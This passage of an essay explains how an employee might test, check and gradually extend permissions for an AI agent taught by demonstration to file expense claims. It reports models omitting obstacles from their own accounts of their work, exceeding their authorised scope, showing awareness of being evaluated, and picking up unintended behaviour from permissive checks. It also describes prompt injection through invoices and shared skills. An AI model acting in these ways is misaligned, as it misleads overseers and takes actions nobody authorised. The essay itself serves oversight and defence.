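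The third study tested a new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster (by 0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly improved (0.18), and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). All three figures are imprecise because the study had so few participants.

These people were checking finished runs, which are longer than a one-page skill, and the employee knows her company's rules better than they knew the price of aquarium passes. She may well notice that the 500-dollar rule is missing. But even a correct skill doesn't guarantee correct behaviour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Other users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy.

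A more demanding review would help. In AppAgent-Claw, a person or another agent reviews the recorded steps alongside the screenshots and confirms which text can safely change. The reviewer can't rearrange the actions, so if the recording captured them wrongly, Song and colleagues advise recording the task again.

Before she sees the agent's drafts, the employee could also write down the correct outcome for a few awkward claims, such as the 612-dollar hotel bill, a claim by the colleague who reports to Omar, and a taxi ride with a lost receipt. She could then compare the drafts with her answers without having to judge whether the process looks reasonable, which is the judgment the participants got wrong.

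### How many trials it takes

If an agent fails on a share p of claims, the chance that it gets n independent claims right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, the employee needs enough successes to make this chance at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

For a failure rate of 1%, n has to be 299, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495.

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed, with no failures |
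|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

A test that allows for one failure needs 473 trials to support the 1% figure. The employee has to choose the number of trials in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if she keeps testing until the results look good enough.

Her recording shows the agent only one case. If the agent then repeats the taxi claim correctly once, she can rule out only failure rates of 95% or more. Repeating the claim many times is still useful, because an agent that succeeds once can fail on the same task later. But even 299 successes on one taxi claim are no evidence that the agent can handle hotel claims.

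The trials have to resemble the claims the agent will handle, and even a random sample can miss the unusual ones. If one claim in 500 involves a foreign currency, 299 random claims have a 55% chance of including none. Testing on 299 claims would also take six years for someone who files 50 a year, and by then the company would probably have replaced both the model and the portal.

A language model can invent 299 receipts in an afternoon, but *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing* (2026) warns against relying on agent-written tests without challenging them. If the model that wrote the skill has wrongly inferred that Dana approves everything, the tests it writes will contain the same mistake. *UI-Mate* describes the same danger in its training tasks, where a reference solution and the program that checks it can "share a semantic blind spot". Old claims that the finance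 office accepted make better tests, because their answers come from the company rather than the model. The agent can redo these claims from the receipts alone, and a program can compare the results with the originals. Colleagues' claims would add variety that the employee's own claims lack.

An agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. This seems unlikely to affect how an agent categorises a taxi claim, but using new claims saved as drafts avoids the problem because they are real work.

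How much testing is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. Suppose checking a claim takes the employee one minute and sorting out a wrong one takes 30. Checking saves time only if the agent gets more than one claim in 30 wrong, and 89 successes in a row would rule out a failure rate that high. If a mistake would take an eight-hour day to sort out, she should keep checking until she can rule out one failure in 480, which takes 1,437 successes in a row. Low stakes therefore do more to make one-shot teaching practical than any realistic amount of testing.

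This calculation assumes that she catches every mistake she checks for. If she catches half of them, checking is worthwhile only when the failure rate is above one in 15, and 44 successes would rule out a rate that high.

### Checks and reports that miss a failure

Once the employee stops looking at every claim, she depends on the agent or a checking program to catch errors. A program could confirm, for example, that the portal contains a claim for 612 dollars with a receipt. But such programs are hard to write correctly. *UI-Mate* used models to write such checks for its training tasks, and kept a check only if it returned 0 for the untouched starting state and 1 for a reference solution. A language model then audited checks that had passed this filter and found that about 18% still didn't match their instructions.

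| Most common faults in the mismatched checks | Share | What it could look like for an expense claim |
|---|---|---|
| Matching that is too strict | 40% | Rejects "612.00" because it expects "612" |
| A test that proves nothing | 23% | Confirms that the form has a total, whatever it is |
| A test of the wrong thing | 19% | Looks at last month's taxi claim |

The 18% overstates how many checks would let a bad claim through, because overly strict matching mostly causes false alarms. The other two faults are more dangerous, and together they affected about 8% of the audited checks. A language model did the auditing and could have made mistakes. The audit covered machine-written training checks, not the benchmark's checks, which people reviewed.

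The team's remedy would also work for the employee. The team tests each check on a plausible but wrong result, which the check should reject, and on a correct result reached in a different way, which it should accept. She could try her check on a hotel claim with the taxi receipt attached, then on a correct claim whose receipt has an unusual file name.

Without a good check, a mostly finished task can easily look finished. *UI-Mate* earned 76.9% of the available partial credit on its 100 office tasks but fully completed only 41%. Its failures included late omissions, such as an empty field or an unsent final notification. In a visa application that required proof of $18,000, the agent misread the documents without a demonstration and submitted a certificate for $12,000. With a demonstration that included cross-checking the figures, it found the right certificate.

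The agent's own account of its work is no substitute for checking it. In two tests described in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as their predecessor.

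If the hotel's invoice were missing from the downloads folder, an agent with this tendency might save the claim without it and report that the claim was ready. The employee can ask for a list of everything the agent skipped or assumed, but she should compare that list with the portal's record.

### Keeping failures small

Four kinds of safeguard limit the damage from mistakes that nobody notices in time.

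Permissions limit what the agent can do, whatever it decides. The agent may misread or ignore an instruction in a skill, such as "press Submit once". But if its account on the portal can't submit claims, a mistake in the skill can't make it submit one. The account could also block changes to bank details and access to colleagues' claims.

If the agent saves each claim as a draft, the employee can correct a wrong category before anyone else sees it. After submission, undo helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. She may be able to withdraw a claim before the company pays it, but she can't withdraw a confidential receipt that the agent has emailed to the wrong person. She should test the undo procedure before relying on it.

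The agent should wait for her approval before any step she can't undo, as Magentic-UI already requires. The approval request should show the amount, recipient and receipt side by side, because a summary of the agent's steps would encourage her to approve just because the process looks reasonable.

Small failures can add up. If a shared skill contains the wrong tax rule, it can produce the same five-dollar error in a thousand claims. The company therefore needs to limit the total amount the agent can claim in a month, as well as the amount of each claim.

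People also get worse at supervising work they no longer do. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) notes that automation can leave people with the rare and difficult cases but without the routine practice they need to handle them. It recommends saving human effort for resolving ambiguities, judging outcomes, deciding which consequences are acceptable and approving exposure to risk. The employee could keep in practice by filing an occasional claim herself.

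### Secrets and hostile instructions

A recording can capture private details unrelated to the task, such as a message from a colleague or the name of a medical bill in the downloads folder. Dots on the screen hide a password from the video, but a recorder that logs keystrokes may still capture it. The employee should sign in and close unrelated windows before she starts recording, and stop as soon as the claim is finished. She should also check the skill for private details before sharing it.

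Later runs can collect secrets too. The *UI-Mate* app saves the screenshots, model inputs and actions from every run, and users can export them as training data. A company should therefore decide who can see these records and when to delete them.

Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it, such as on a web page or in a document, hoping the agent will treat it as a command. An agent that files expenses is exposed because it has to read invoices written by strangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on resistance to such attacks.

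Demonstrations offer only partial protection. An agent like *UI-Mate* learns to follow the current screen over the recording when the two differ, which is right when a button has moved but risky when the screen contains instructions from an attacker. The agent should take amounts and dates from an invoice, but never new goals. It may fail to keep these apart, so the limits on its account matter here as well.

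A shared skill deserves more suspicion than an invoice because the agent is meant to follow the skill's instructions. Installing a stranger's skill is much like running a stranger's program. The company should know who wrote the skill, review every change to it, and give the agent only the access it needs to use the skill.

### Whether imitation is safer than pursuing outcomes

Some people would trust an agent more because it learned from a person. An imitator does what the demonstrator would do, so if the demonstrator would never forge a receipt, a good imitator almost never will. A system that searches for whatever gets claims accepted might learn to forge receipts because forgery works.

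A short calculation supports this. Let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that the imitator and the demonstrator give to any event E. Then

P_imitator(E) ≤ P_demonstrator(E) + δ.

If the employee never forges receipts and δ is 0.001, the imitator forges one in at most one claim out of 1,000. Suppose a developer has this imitator prepare 1,000 versions of a claim and keeps the one that scores best on an automatic check. If each version has a 0.001 chance of containing a forgery and the check gives forgeries the highest score, this selection raises the chance of ending up with a forged claim from 0.1% to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

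The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda has a guarantee based on similar reasoning. A language-model agent with a recording in its input doesn't inherit that guarantee, because its tendencies come from earlier training, some of which rewards outcomes. *UI-Mate* first learned to copy successful sessions, but its second stage of training rewarded task completion "rather than action imitation". Adding a demonstration doesn't change that objective. Incomplete or permissive checks can also shape these tendencies, and the *UI-Mate* team found that such checks reinforced unintended behaviour more readily in its smaller model.

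Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that OpenAI attributed misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol to "overeagerness to complete the task" and to reading users' instructions too permissively. A recorded demonstration is easy to read permissively because it contains no prohibitions. An overeager agent could assume that the employee would allow any shortcut she didn't take.

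One test measures whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its intended scope. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This improvement came with a new model rather than a better recording of the demonstration.

Imitating people also has limits. An agent that faithfully copies someone who rounds her fares up will overcharge the company on every claim. Strict replay, the closest current systems come to pure imitation, could file the hotel bill as a taxi ride. A demonstration still makes an agent easier to supervise, because any departure from the demonstrated steps is a reason to look more closely.

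### A schedule for the expense claim

The employee can extend the agent's permissions one step at a time. The numbers below use the earlier assumption that checking a claim takes one minute and correcting a mistake takes 30 minutes.

| What the agent may do | Evidence that permits it |
|---|---|
| Redo old claims in a test copy of the portal | She has compared the skill with the recording and removed any secrets |
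| Save new claims as drafts, which she checks and submits | It has redone 29 varied old claims in a row correctly, and its account can't submit |
| Submit her own taxi claims of up to 100 dollars, with a receipt | She has found no mistakes in 89 such drafts in a row, the completion check rejects deliberately wrong claims, and she has successfully withdrawn a test claim |
| Submit her own hotel claims below 500 dollars | It has met the same standard on 89 hotel drafts |
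| Prepare larger claims, colleagues' claims and claims without a receipt | She or the colleague approves each one before submission |

Few people take enough taxis to collect the 89 drafts alone. Colleagues who use the same skill, model and portal could combine their results, as long as their claims are similar. A company with 30 small taxi claims a week would have enough drafts in three weeks.

After the agent starts submitting claims, the employee should still check a random one in ten. If a new fault affected every taxi claim, she would check a faulty one after ten taxi claims on average. With a limit of 100 dollars per claim, typically no more than about 1,000 dollars would be at risk by then, and the company could recover much of it from later payments.

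A kind of claim should go back to the draft stage whenever the agent makes a mistake on it, the model or skill changes, or the form is redesigned. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* recommends giving each approved lesson a version and a scope, and reusing it only while that scope remains valid. If the company lowered its approval limit from 500 dollars to 300, the agent could keep submitting small taxi claims, but its permission to submit hotel claims would need to change the same day.
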